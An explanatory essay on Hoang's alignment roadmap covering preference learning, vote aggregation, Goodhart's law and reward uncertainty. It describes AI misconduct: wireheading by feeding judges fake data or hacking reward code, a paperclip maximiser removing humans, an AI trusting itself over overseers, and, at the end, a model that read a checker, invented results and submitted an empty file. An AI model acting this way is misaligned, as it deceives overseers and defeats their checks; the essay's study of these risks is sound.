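# Lê Nguyên Hoang's "A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment"

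## What is the roadmap, and why did Hoang write it?

*A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* is a research programme by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang on alignment, the problem of making the goals of algorithms match what people want. Hoang posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in September 2018 and revised it three times, last in February 2020. He divides the problem into five jobs, from collecting data to taking actions, and lists open questions under each. He reports no experiments. In the first version, titled *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem*, Hoang (2018) warns that the plan will be "full of gaps and false good ideas". He thought a partial solution was needed soon, and he wanted scholars, engineers and decision-makers to see where they could each help.

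Hoang earned his doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal and then was a postdoc at MIT. According to the speaker page of AMLD, a machine learning conference, he had worked since 2016 as a science communicator at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. In *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, the biography on his website, he calls himself a "scientist and science communicator" there and lists the YouTube channels he ran, including Science4All and ZettaBytes. His concern in the paper about faulty and malicious participants draws on work by EPFL colleagues, and early versions of the paper recommend those two channels as training material.

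### The ideas it builds on

An objective function is the quantity that an algorithm maximises. In the 2019 version, alignment means matching that quantity to human preferences. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post for each user of a platform, shows why this is hard. If its objective is minutes watched, it favours a video that a viewer watches for twenty minutes and later regrets over a five-minute video that teaches her something she is glad to know.

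Minutes watched may have been a fair sign of a video's quality before the software began ranking videos by it. Once it does, creators make their videos longer and more provocative to increase watch time. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hoang gives school grades, GDP and academic citation counts as human examples, and expects AI systems to exploit any proxy for human values in ways their designers did not foresee.

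The roadmap assumes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. At time t, the program observes a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The world then moves, partly by chance, to a new state sₜ₊₁. The program receives a reward Rₜ, a number that depends on both states and the action, and adjusts its internal parameters. The goal is to maximize the expected value of Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a video recommender, the state is what the platform knows about a user, the action is the video it shows, and the reward might be minutes watched. The same program would learn to act differently if given a different reward, which is why most of the roadmap is about where the reward should come from.

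Hoang gives each of the five jobs to a character:

- Erin collects data from the world.
- Dave infers from the data which states of the world are likely.
- Charlie scores how desirable those states are.
- Bob turns the scores into rewards.
- Alice chooses the actions.

The five characters need not be separate programs. Merging Charlie and Dave, for example, might save computation. The roadmap is end to end because errors in one part affect the parts that rely on it. If fake accounts flood Erin's data, Dave will describe the world inaccurately, Charlie will score that description, and Alice will act on the result, even if all three do their own jobs well.

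### Four versions

Hoang posted the first text on 4 September 2018 and a revision on 21 October 2018, both under the title *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem*. He took the term "value-loading" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for getting moral values into a machine. On 25 February 2019 Hoang gave the paper its present title and replaced "moral values" with "human preferences". He kept much of the wording, and in the passages on funding and training he mostly just changed "value-loading" to "alignment". The text of 25 February 2020 is much shorter, and its title page has "End-to-End Robust" where the listing has "Robust End-to-End". Hoang also changed his method for learning preferences between versions.

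The larger change is in how he argues. The 2018 version has thirteen subsections before the roadmap on why the problem is urgent and hard. Hoang suggests there that, aside from addressing a few short-term dangers such as war and biological risks, working on AI safety may be the best way to do good today. A part on non-technical work follows the roadmap. He complains that people dismiss talk of human-level AI as nonsense, and that critics mock the oddest claims of its believers as though everyone made them. He wants better debating habits, more money, university courses, and conjectures elegant enough to tempt mathematicians, even if the conjectures turn out not to help.

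The complaint about respectability is now dated. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

The 2020 version drops the long case for urgency and the non-technical part. In it, Hoang argues from recommender systems and the moderation of hate speech. A platform that removes hateful posts has to decide which posts are hateful, but people disagree about that, and no staff could read everything. This is an alignment problem whatever one believes about the arrival of human-level AI. Hoang had already pointed out in the 2018 text that a video on suicide methods may be harmless to most viewers and unacceptable to recommend to some, but he used the example to support an argument that relied on a date for human-level AI.

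### The 2025 forecast

Hoang argued in 2018 that even a small probability of human-level AI arriving soon was enough to justify years of safety work, because safety is about bad cases. He did not claim that it was near. He first gives a probability of at least 1% by 2025, but a few paragraphs later he gives at least 10%, and he does not reconcile the two figures.

His evidence is two surveys. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, heard from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, 21% of those they contacted. Grace and colleagues defined human-level AI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast, made in 2016, gave this a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress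 in Artificial Intelligence*, had 170 replies from four groups in 2012 and 2013. They used a less demanding definition, a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and the median date for a 10% chance of this was 2022. Hoang gives only the stricter definition, in a footnote, and presents the two forecasts as if they concerned the same event.

A better reason to doubt the 10% is that the survey answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is logically close to the other question, but the date for a 10% chance moved from nine years away to twenty, and the date for a 50% chance from 45 years to 122. On the crude assumption that the chance is the same every year, 10% over twenty years works out at 1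 − 0.9^(9/20), or about 4.6%, over nine. The answers to the reworded question therefore still support Hoang's 1%, but not his 10%.

Hoang knew that the survey was weak, and he tries to use this to support his case. He argues that if experts are unreliable, we should be less certain, and that more uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. This works if the forecast's spread widens while its middle stays the same. But a poor survey is also a reason to move the middle, and it could move later as easily as earlier.

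Hoang uses the game of Go to argue that experts underestimate the speed of AI progress. He writes that the median expert expected machines to need another 12 years to reach human level, and that DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached it a few months after the survey. He misreads the question, in which Grace and colleagues asked when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They cited AlphaGo as a program that had needed vastly more practice, and the median answer was 17.6 years. In any case, AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, before the survey opened in May.

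Two further arguments carry some weight, though less than Hoang gives them. The first comes from Alan Turing, who thought the main obstacle to machine intelligence was the size of the program required. Hoang compares the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ synapses with the 10¹¹ bits of the largest AI systems of 2017, and expects AI to pass the brain by 2025. The gap was a factor of ten thousand, and size alone doesn't determine what a system can do. He also argues that whenever progress surprises us, we should bring our forecasts forward. This is right but incomplete, because years without a breakthrough don't make the news, so a list of surprises will tend to support earlier forecasts.

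Hoang then moves from human-level AI to a possible "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves much faster than people could improve them. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching human level. Multiplying this by Hoang's 10% for human-level AI gives a 1% chance that both happen.

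The year 2025 ended without AI that met the strict definition. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks a similar prediction, AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, as missed. Progress since then has been fast. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had stood open for 167 years. But it also notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so AI still can't do every task unaided. The lack of such AI by the end of 2025 does not refute Hoang, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

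Hoang's broader hunch that experts underestimate the speed of AI progress has held up better than the example he gave for it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. Experts still disagree as much as they did in 2018 about when advanced AI will arrive. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, cites an expert panel whose median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050. The panel defines it as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost.

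### What the design takes for granted

The 2020 version calls the objective function the "greatest lever" on what an algorithm does. Hoang had given the reasoning in 2018 with a stock example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a machine has reason to turn the whole economy over to paperclips and to remove any humans who get in the way. Almost any other goal would also give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources. If the harm follows from the goal, the goal is the thing to repair. I̶t̶ 

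holds only if a trained system ends up pursuing the objective that its designers wrote down. Training can also produce a system that pursues something which merely went along with reward during training, and a better objective does not rule that out.

Hoang also requires that safety add little cost or delay, because he concludes that developers will otherwise ignore it. Companies and countries are racing, the benefits of AI in medicine and transport are large, and nobody in one country will halt deployment while another carries on. His own design may not meet this requirement, since he concedes that obeying Bob's rewards could be "computationally very demanding" for a small company's AI, and he wants many copies of each character so that the system survives the failure of a few.

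Hoang rejects two rival approaches as insufficient, partly because of cost. Some researchers had proposed changing how an AI learns so that it neither seeks nor resists interruption, but Hoang replies that competing developers may find such limits too expensive. Others had proposed an AI that is unsure of its own goal and therefore lets a better-informed human switch it off. This requires a human who can judge when the AI is going wrong and, if necessary, do its job, but no human can do that for a recommender that serves billions of people. An AI more intelligent than its overseers would also probably trust its own judgment over theirs. These objections show that an off switch is not enough on its own, but Hoang leaves open whether Bob should have one.

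People will never agree on a perfect morality, so Hoang aims only for an objective whose values are "good enough" to avoid catastrophes such as world destruction or major discrimination. This makes the task conceivable, but Goodhart's law poses a problem, because a score that is roughly right about the world as it is can go badly wrong once a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. Hoang does not say how large an error the design could tolerate.

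Hoang's most provocative assumption is that "humans are liabilities". People get tired, drunk and angry, and others can deceive or blackmail them, so a safe system should rely on them as little as possible, as in cryptography. Yet the roadmap's standard of desirability comes entirely from people. In the 2018 version, Charlie learns from what humans do and combines individuals' values. Anyone who can mislead the person at the off-switch can also mislead the people whose judgments train Charlie.

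Hoang's best reply would be that relying on many people's judgments is safer than relying on one guard. Suppose 1,001 people score an outcome, and 100 of them are corrupt and give it the top mark. The median then moves only from the 451st to the 501st of the 901 honest scores, counted from the bottom. But using the median doesn't protect against a mistake that most people share, and Hoang thinks our present moral views are "almost surely undesirable". He proposes to correct for this by estimating what people would want if they were better informed, but the evidence for that estimate also has to come from people. The claim is defensible in a narrower form, that no single person should be the last line of defence. Even then, it fits awkwardly with the 2020 version, in which Alice is supposed to ask for help when unsure.

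## How does the roadmap get from raw data to a judgment of what is desirable?

### Collecting data and describing the world

Any large AI system can already learn from the internet, but Hoang thinks the internet alone is a poor foundation because it mixes reliable material with fake news, fraudulent entries, hacked posts and corrupted files. Erin (called Steve in the 2018 version) should therefore also collect her own data. His example is satellite images, which researchers have analyzed with machine learning to estimate poverty and agricultural productivity.

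Hoang proposes using cryptography for data that comes from others. A digital signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. If many computers store the record and keep agreeing on its contents even when some of them are faulty or malicious, the record is easy to trace and hard to rewrite. Neither measure helps if the signer lied, for example if a hospital signed a false death count.

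The more data Erin collects about individuals, the better Charlie can estimate what they want, but the more harm a leak would do. One remedy Hoang lists is differential privacy, which adds randomness so that the results reveal very little about any one person. In a simple version, each person tosses a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. On heads, she tells the truth. On tails, she tosses again and answers yes for heads or no for tails. If 30% of people would truthfully answer yes, about 40% will say yes. An analyst can work back from 40% to 30%, but can't tell whether any particular yes is truthful. The randomness averages out over a million people but not over a village, so results for small groups lose the most accuracy. Privacy also conflicts with Hoang's recommendation to store data in records that nobody can rewrite, because personal information in them can't be deleted.

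Honest data can mislead too. Hoang points out that an image search for chief executives may return a larger share of men than there are among actual chief executives. Other people will mislead on purpose, because Alice's actions will matter to many of them. Dave should therefore work like a good journalist and check sources against one another. His formal tool is Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

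Here T is a theory about the world and D is the data. P(T) is the probability of the theory before seeing the data, and P(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. Dividing by P(D), the overall probability of the data, makes the results for all the theories add up to 1. A theory may include the claim that somebody hacked the data. Suppose a health video collects 10,000 approving comments overnight. Dave starts out 90% confident that any given video's audience is genuine. He thinks a genuine audience would produce such a burst 1% of the time, and a campaign of fake accounts would produce one 50% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the fake campaign and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the genuine audience. Dividing 0.05 by the total, 0.059, puts the probability of a fake campaign at about 85%.

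The other theory still has a 15% probability, and the video might be a warning about a real outbreak. Hoang concludes that Dave should report a distribution of likely states of the world instead of only the most likely one. There will be far too many to list, so Dave would draw a sample of plausible ones. Charlie scores each of them and passes the spread of scores to Bob, who can also see from it how uncertain the verdict is. This all depends on Dave considering the right theories and estimating their probabilities well, which is harder when an attacker knows that sudden bursts look suspicious and posts 200 comments a day instead.

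Hoang calls the choice of language for Dave's report the "world description problem" and leaves it open. It would be useful if people could read the report, but it might run to billions of pages, and its language would have to change as Dave's understanding grew. The choice matters because Charlie can score only what the description contains. If Dave describes a platform's users only by their viewing time and complaints, their loneliness cannot affect the score. Merging Dave with Charlie would remove the need for a shared language, but outsiders could then no longer check the facts separately from the values.

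### Learning what one person wants

The 2020 version gives Charlie a simple kind of evidence, which is people's choices between two options. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. Each option i has a score θᵢ, and the probability that a person chooses i over j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Charlie looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the gaps affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and the scale has no natural zero. The size of a gap reflects how reliably a person chooses, which is different from how much she cares. She might pick the same one of two soups 99 times out of 100 and hardly mind getting the other.

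People reveal something about their preferences all day by what they do, without having to spend time comparing options. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds actions that earn a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the actions people take. Hoang proposed this method for inferring human values in the 2018 version. He saw that it needs a further step, because people often act for their own benefit and Charlie is meant to infer what they think is good for the world. Hoang assumes that we can "somehow" separate selfish rewards from altruistic ones, which is hard because different motives can produce the same action. A commuter who drives past a stranded motorist may be indifferent to him, or she may be late for work.

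People also act against their own preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), which Hoang cites, describes an agent who goes to a doughnut shop more often than to a vegetarian café. On one occasion, he acts as if he knows he gives in to doughnuts and plans around it. A model that allowed for such planning gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 human subjects agreed. The margin of error was seven points, so the human result is hard to distinguish from an even split. The experiment does show how much the inferred preference depends on the model's assumptions, since a model without temptation would count visits and infer that he preferred doughnuts.

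### Combining people who disagree

Once Charlie has each person's scores, it has to combine them. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Hoang therefore accepts an imperfect rule. He is most interested in majority judgment, in which everyone scores a state of the world and the group's score is the median.

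Suppose five people give scores of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The median is 5 and the mean is 5.4. If the last person changes her 9 to 100, the mean rises to 23.6 but the median is still 5. She gains nothing by exaggerating if the system uses the median, which is valuable when people will try to manipulate it.

The median can also fail to reflect the views of a large minority. If 60% of people score a policy at 8 and the other 40% score it at 0, the group's score is 8. In the 2018 and 2019 versions, Hoang suggests taking a low quantile instead, such as 10%, so that a state of the world scores badly whenever more than a tenth of the people think it bad. The 2020 version drops this suggestion. A good reason to drop it, though perhaps not Hoang's, is that a low quantile is easier to manipulate. Among 1,001 voters, about a hundred fake accounts could make any option score badly by giving it the lowest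 mark, whereas with a median the attackers would need to be close to half of the total.

Majority judgment also assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's, which Hoang doubts. He cites John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that a person's choices determine her utilities only up to a change of zero and unit. Suppose John scores two outcomes, X and Y, at 5 and 4, Jane scores them at 3 and 6, and Jim at 7 and 4. The medians are 5 for X and 4 for Y, so X wins. If Jim adds 3 to both of his scores, he still prefers X by the same margin, but the medians become 5 and 6, and Y wins. The comparison model makes this problem worse because it leaves everyone's zero undetermined. Someone has to choose a common scale, as the designers of Tournesol later had to do.

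Even with a common scale, there can be too many options for people to compare. An algorithm with d yes-or-no settings has 2^d possible versions, which is 1,024 for ten settings and more than a billion for thirty. People could vote on each setting separately, but then a voter couldn't say that they want a strict filter only if users can appeal quickly.

Virtual democracy gets round this by learning a model of each voter and letting the models vote on each decision as it comes up. Hoang's example is a system that Lee, Kusbit and colleagues built with 412 Food Rescue and described in *WeBuildAI* (2019). Volunteers for this Pittsburgh nonprofit drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that can use it. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The researchers recruited 23 people from among the staff, donors,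 recipients and volunteers. Each person answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The two differed in factors such as travel time, the poverty rate of the area and the weeks since the last donation. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each factor.

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all m possible recipients. Under the Borda rule, the recipient in place k gets m − k points, and the one with the highest total wins. Because the rule uses only rankings, nobody gains by giving generous scores, but it also doesn't count how strongly people feel. On average, the participants wanted staff to have 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%, and Lee and colleagues weighted the models accordingly.

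Lee and colleagues then ran the system on 1,760 past donations. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 means that one organisation gets everything, the staff's choices had scored 68 and the algorithm's scored 42. The median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and more of the food went to poor areas. These results are encouraging, but the staff's choices were easy to improve on, partly because staff tended to remember the same recipients. Picking recipients at random was more equal than the algorithm, with a score of 32. A harder test is whether the models represent their voters. They checked the learned models of 14 participants against 50 new choices by each person, and the models matched between 56% and 94% of them. A match of 56% is barely better than chance, but the explicit scoring rules written by the same participant matched 80%. The 15 participants who finished the study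 chose whether their learned model or their scoring rules would vote for them, while the other eight had only a learned model. A human dispatcher makes the final decision.

The same problem now arises in training language models. Developers commonly ask many people to compare pairs of answers, then fit a single set of Bradley-Terry scores to all the comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this amounts to an election. With enough data and no limits on the scores, the fitted scores rank answers by how often each would beat a randomly drawn rival, which is the Borda rule again. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. But A beats a random rival 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%. B therefore gets the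 top score, though A would win if C were removed. B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developers may not know that they have chosen a voting rule.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that a model can score one answer above another even though everyone preferred the other. This can happen because a practical model has to score new answers, so it computes scores from features that answers share. The proof does not show how common such cases are. Pooling people's comparisons also loses information. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split between two passionate camps. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under some assumptions. This supports Hoang's plan to estimate each person's scores first and then combine them by a rule that everyone can see, although the plan needs more data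 from each person.

Another option is to avoid combining people's views into one score. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish systems that present a range of views, systems that follow whichever view a user specifies, and systems that give each answer as often as a population would. They warn that a model can match a population overall and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour an option, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the total of 50% right. None of the 70 works they reviewed met their criteria for testing whether a model covers the range of views within a country or a subgroup. Chatbots can present several views, but a platform must either remove a post or leave it up, so Charlie can't avoid aggregation altogether.

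### What people would prefer to prefer

Hoang does not think present preferences should determine what is desirable, even after a fair vote. He distinguishes them from volitions, which *Tournesol* (2021), the paper on the video-rating platform, defines as "what we would prefer to prefer". A man who watches celebrity gossip until two in the morning prefers it at that moment but may wish he didn't.

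One way to get closer to volitions is to ask people what they want instead of watching what they click on, but this helps less than one might hope. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares tweets ranked by engagement with tweets ranked by users' stated preferences. As a side effect, ranking by stated preferences showed people more tweets from their own political side. A study of Facebook had found the reverse for race and religion. The difference may arise because the researchers had selected about half of the pool of tweets by engagement, which may have left few civil posts from the other side. Or people may favour their own side on reflection as well as on impulse.

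Hoang wants to go further than asking people what they want. In the 2018 version, he pairs each person's "current me" with a "me++", whose preferences are those she would have if she were smarter, had thought much longer about morality and had analysed all imaginable data. He links this to coherent extrapolated volition, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that machines should follow the values we would adopt if we knew far more and had far longer to reflect. The 2020 version uses the plainer term "better selves" and drops Yudkowsky's phrase, though it still cites his 2004 essay.

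The early versions rest on the claim that me++ would be "more right" than current me. Hoang's evidence is that we now reject many older moral views on slavery, homosexuality and the treatment of women. This is good evidence that some of our present views will also look wrong one day, but weaker evidence that reflection leads to the truth, because we are judging the change by the views we ended up with, and would do so whichever way our views had changed. These changes also came in large part from people who had suffered under the old views gaining the power to object, not only from individuals knowing more and thinking longer.

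Someone also has to decide what counts as better. More accurate information is a fairly uncontroversial improvement, but Hoang also wants Charlie to remove cognitive biases, and people disagree about what is a bias. Some would call it a bias to care more about your own child than about a stranger's, while others would think something was wrong with a person who didn't. If the designers settle this, they build their own values into the system's account of what everyone's better self would want.

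The food donation project provided a small test when participants chose between their learned models and their written rules. One staff member had written idealistic rules that favoured poor areas, but she chose the model learned from her answers because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Lee and colleagues also describe a recipient who chose his written rules, although they predicted his answers less accurately than the model did (76% against 90%). He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. Both had reflected, but they disagreed about whether rules or case-by-case answers were the better guide, and Charlie could not have predicted their choices from a general theory of better selves.

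Hoang treats finding better selves' values as mostly a prediction problem and wants Charlie to report a distribution of likely values. In 2018 he suggested combining many imperfect measures, such as the human development index and counts of healthy years of life, so that no single one dominates. But nobody can check a prediction about better selves, because nobody can observe a person who has analysed all imaginable data. A more modest version would be testable. Charlie could predict what a viewer will think next week of tonight's videos, or how a group's opinions will shift after it has heard both sides, and then check whether the prediction was right.

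Hoang expects the verdicts of our better selves to shock us, and people don't usually give up a moral conviction because a machine predicts, even correctly, that they will one day abandon it. He therefore proposes a separate research problem, the "individual improvement problem", of how to bring people to accept the judgments they would eventually hold. He is right that persuading people is better than imposing the verdicts on them. But a system that is good at changing minds can make its own predictions come true. If Charlie predicts that a viewer will come to value some cause, and the recommender then shows him a year of films in favour of it, the viewer's agreement at the end proves very little. In a fairer test, he would know beforehand what the system was trying to persuade him of and how, see the best case against it, and be free to stop.

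## How does the roadmap turn that judgment into safe action?

### Looking ahead and asking for help

Alice is the only one of the five characters who acts freely. Hoang expects most of her actions to be messages sent over the internet, which could be dangerous if, for example, one told a 3D printer to make killer drones. He also lets her see everything Erin collects and draw her own conclusions from it, because a powerful system that lacked relevant data would overlook side effects. As a result, Alice will know about as much as the characters who judge her, and may know where they are likely to be wrong.

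Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, but some errors are too harmful to make even once, so Alice should simulate many ways events could unfold before she acts. For example, a recommender could simulate how ten videos about a disease would affect an anxious viewer over the next month before showing her any of them. Looking ahead also makes it possible to penalize Alice for planning to replace the code that computes her reward. That penalty might stop her, whereas no later reward can correct her once she has replaced the code. But Alice judges the futures she simulates by her objective, so if that objective is bad, foresight will help her pursue it more effectively.

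In the 2020 version, Alice should also ask for help when she is unsure. Hoang argues that a low error rate is not enough, because an algorithm that is right 99.9999% of the time and makes a billion decisions a day still makes 1,000 mistakes a day. If these mistakes were random, most might be trivial, but attackers look for them. Someone who finds that a slight change gets a violent video past the filter can upload a thousand altered copies, so the error rate on ordinary uploads is a poor guide to the harm.

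Asking people for help would be practical. If Alice referred one decision in 10,000 to them, they would receive 100,000 cases a day, which 200 reviewers could handle at 500 cases each. This would catch mistakes she suspects she is making, but attackers prefer the cases in which she is wrong and confident, and she won't refer those. Image classifiers have this weakness, since a change too small for a person to notice can make them mislabel a picture.

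### Why Bob can't just pass on the score

Charlie gives Bob a distribution of scores, and the obvious reward for Alice is the average. She could raise it by improving the world. She could also feed Erin fake data so that Dave describes a world Charlie considers ideal, or hack Dave's or Charlie's computations. The last two methods are wireheading, in which an agent raises its reward by corrupting how that reward is computed. In Hoang's worst case, Alice finds that deception yields the highest reward and spends all of Earth's resources on it. In a milder case, a recommender rewarded according to a well-being survey learns to send the survey only to cheerful people.

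Hoang's remedy is for Bob to reward Alice more when the characters who judge her do their jobs well. Bob would raise her reward when Erin's data is reliable and lower it when Dave or Charlie reports uncertainty. He should also reward good communication among the characters. A second AI could test Dave by trying to expose his mistakes. All this takes money and computing power that Alice could have spent on improving the world, so Bob has to balance improving the system against improving the world.

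The 2020 version calls the aim "programmed corrigibility". "Corrigible" usually describes an AI that lets people correct it. Hoang also wants Alice to want to improve the system that judges her, and ideally to make it more powerful than she is. Bob could also reward her for proving that she has behaved correctly. Computer scientists have designed proofs that a weak computer can check even if only a much stronger one could produce them, so Bob could still check Alice's proofs if she became much more powerful than him. Such a proof could show that Alice ran the intended program, but not that the program was a good one.

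Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest act has an average score of 10 with an uncertainty of 5. A corrupting act has an average score of 100 with an uncertainty of 60, because Dave notices that the data look odd. If Bob rewards Alice with the average score, she chooses the corrupting act. If he subtracts a penalty of twice the uncertainty, the honest act gets 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 and the corrupting act gets 100 − 2 × 60 = −20, so she chooses the honest act.

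The size of the penalty has to be right, though. At 1.5 times the uncertainty, corruption still scores 10 to honesty's 2.5, and honesty scores higher only when the multiple is above about 1.64. But if doing nothing scores 0 with no uncertainty, Alice will prefer to do nothing once the multiple passes 2. Bob would have to choose a multiple within this narrow range without knowing the numbers in advance.

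A different formula makes his task easier. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study the training of language models on human feedback. They replace an uncertain reward r with

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the possible values of r, and β sets the degree of caution. When β is very large, the result is close to the ordinary average, and when β is very small, it is close to the worst case. If r follows a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the average minus the squared uncertainty divided by 2β. With β = 10, the honest act earns 8.75 and the corrupting act earns −80. Any β between about 1.3 and 19 makes honesty better than both corruption and doing nothing. The formula requires a distribution of rewards, which is what Charlie is supposed to supply, but Hahami and colleagues note that standard reward models give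 only a single number and no principled measure of uncertainty.

Neither formula works if Alice can manipulate the uncertainty estimate. If she lowers the reported uncertainty to 1, corruption earns 100 − 2 × 1 = 98 with the first formula and 99.95 with the second. She may not need a separate hack to do this, since fake data that agree across many apparently independent sources would make Dave both wrong and confident. The remedy therefore needs an uncertainty estimate that Alice can't manipulate, and Hoang calls estimating the components' performance an open problem.

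The penalty could also do harm without any deception. The system can become more certain about what viewers want by making them more predictable, for example by showing a man only football until he watches nothing else.

A penalty much like Bob's has worked in simple simulated environments. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), the agent gives less weight to a reward when its own estimates disagree or when simulated human raters disagree. This reduced reward hacking, meaning high reward without the intended result, by up to 93.6%. But Singha assumes that large errors in the reward come with high uncertainty, and a wireheading Alice would try to make that assumption false.

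Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by all judges can't be detected from their scores. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all five judges may be 5 points too high. The judges agree and their scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors. For a health recommender, Bob might use a hand count of hospital admissions, if Alice couldn't influence the count.

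### When a higher score means a worse result

Errors in Charlie's scores can do harm even if Alice never tampers with anything. Here the roadmap relies on a mathematical result about Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the current version of that result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They write the measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ, then examine how M and G correlate among only the options with the highest M, since a maximiser chooses those.

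Among the top options, the correlation between the measure and the goal depends on how common very large errors are. If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. The danger arises when the error is independent of the goal and follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal one, with a sufficiently thicker tail than the goal's. The correlation can then become negative, so that options with a higher measure tend to be worse.

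For example, suppose G lies between 0 and 1, and the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to x^−3.5. Errors above any given threshold then average 5/3 of that threshold. Among options that measure more than 4, those with G = 1 have errors above 3. These errors average 5, so the options measure 6 on average. Options with G = 0 have errors above 4, which average 6.67, so these worthless options measure higher on average than those with G = 1.

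With a bounded goal like this one, the damage is limited. As selection becomes stricter, the goal's expected value rises, then falls back to what it would have been without any selection. As a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 to the goal is safe for picking the top 14% of options but not a smaller share. A recommender that picks ten videos from a million is far more selective than that.

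Independence is the condition that fits the roadmap least, because an Alice who corrupts her judges creates the error herself. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without independence, maximising the measure can push the expected goal down without limit if the largest errors are most likely in the worst states of the world. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct another case in which a dependent, heavy-tailed error drives the goal to its minimum. But they also find that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving even while its correlation with the measure fades.

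These proofs are about distributions and don't establish whether real reward systems have heavy-tailed errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the tails of reward models for language models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails arise when an algorithm changes the people it serves. They simulated a recommender whose user has a fixed taste but gives answers that drift towards whatever he has already watched. The measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate with the highest measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best scored 56,539. The simulated user's taste is a single number, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer the simulation as compelling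 evidence about real platforms. But it illustrates why a test on fixed data can mislead, since that data can't include the changes an algorithm will cause.

### What trained models do

Language models already exploit weaknesses in how people check their work. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. One task was to prepare data, train a small model and report its performance. The automatic check confirmed only that a model file existed and that the report contained numbers in the right places. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty model file.

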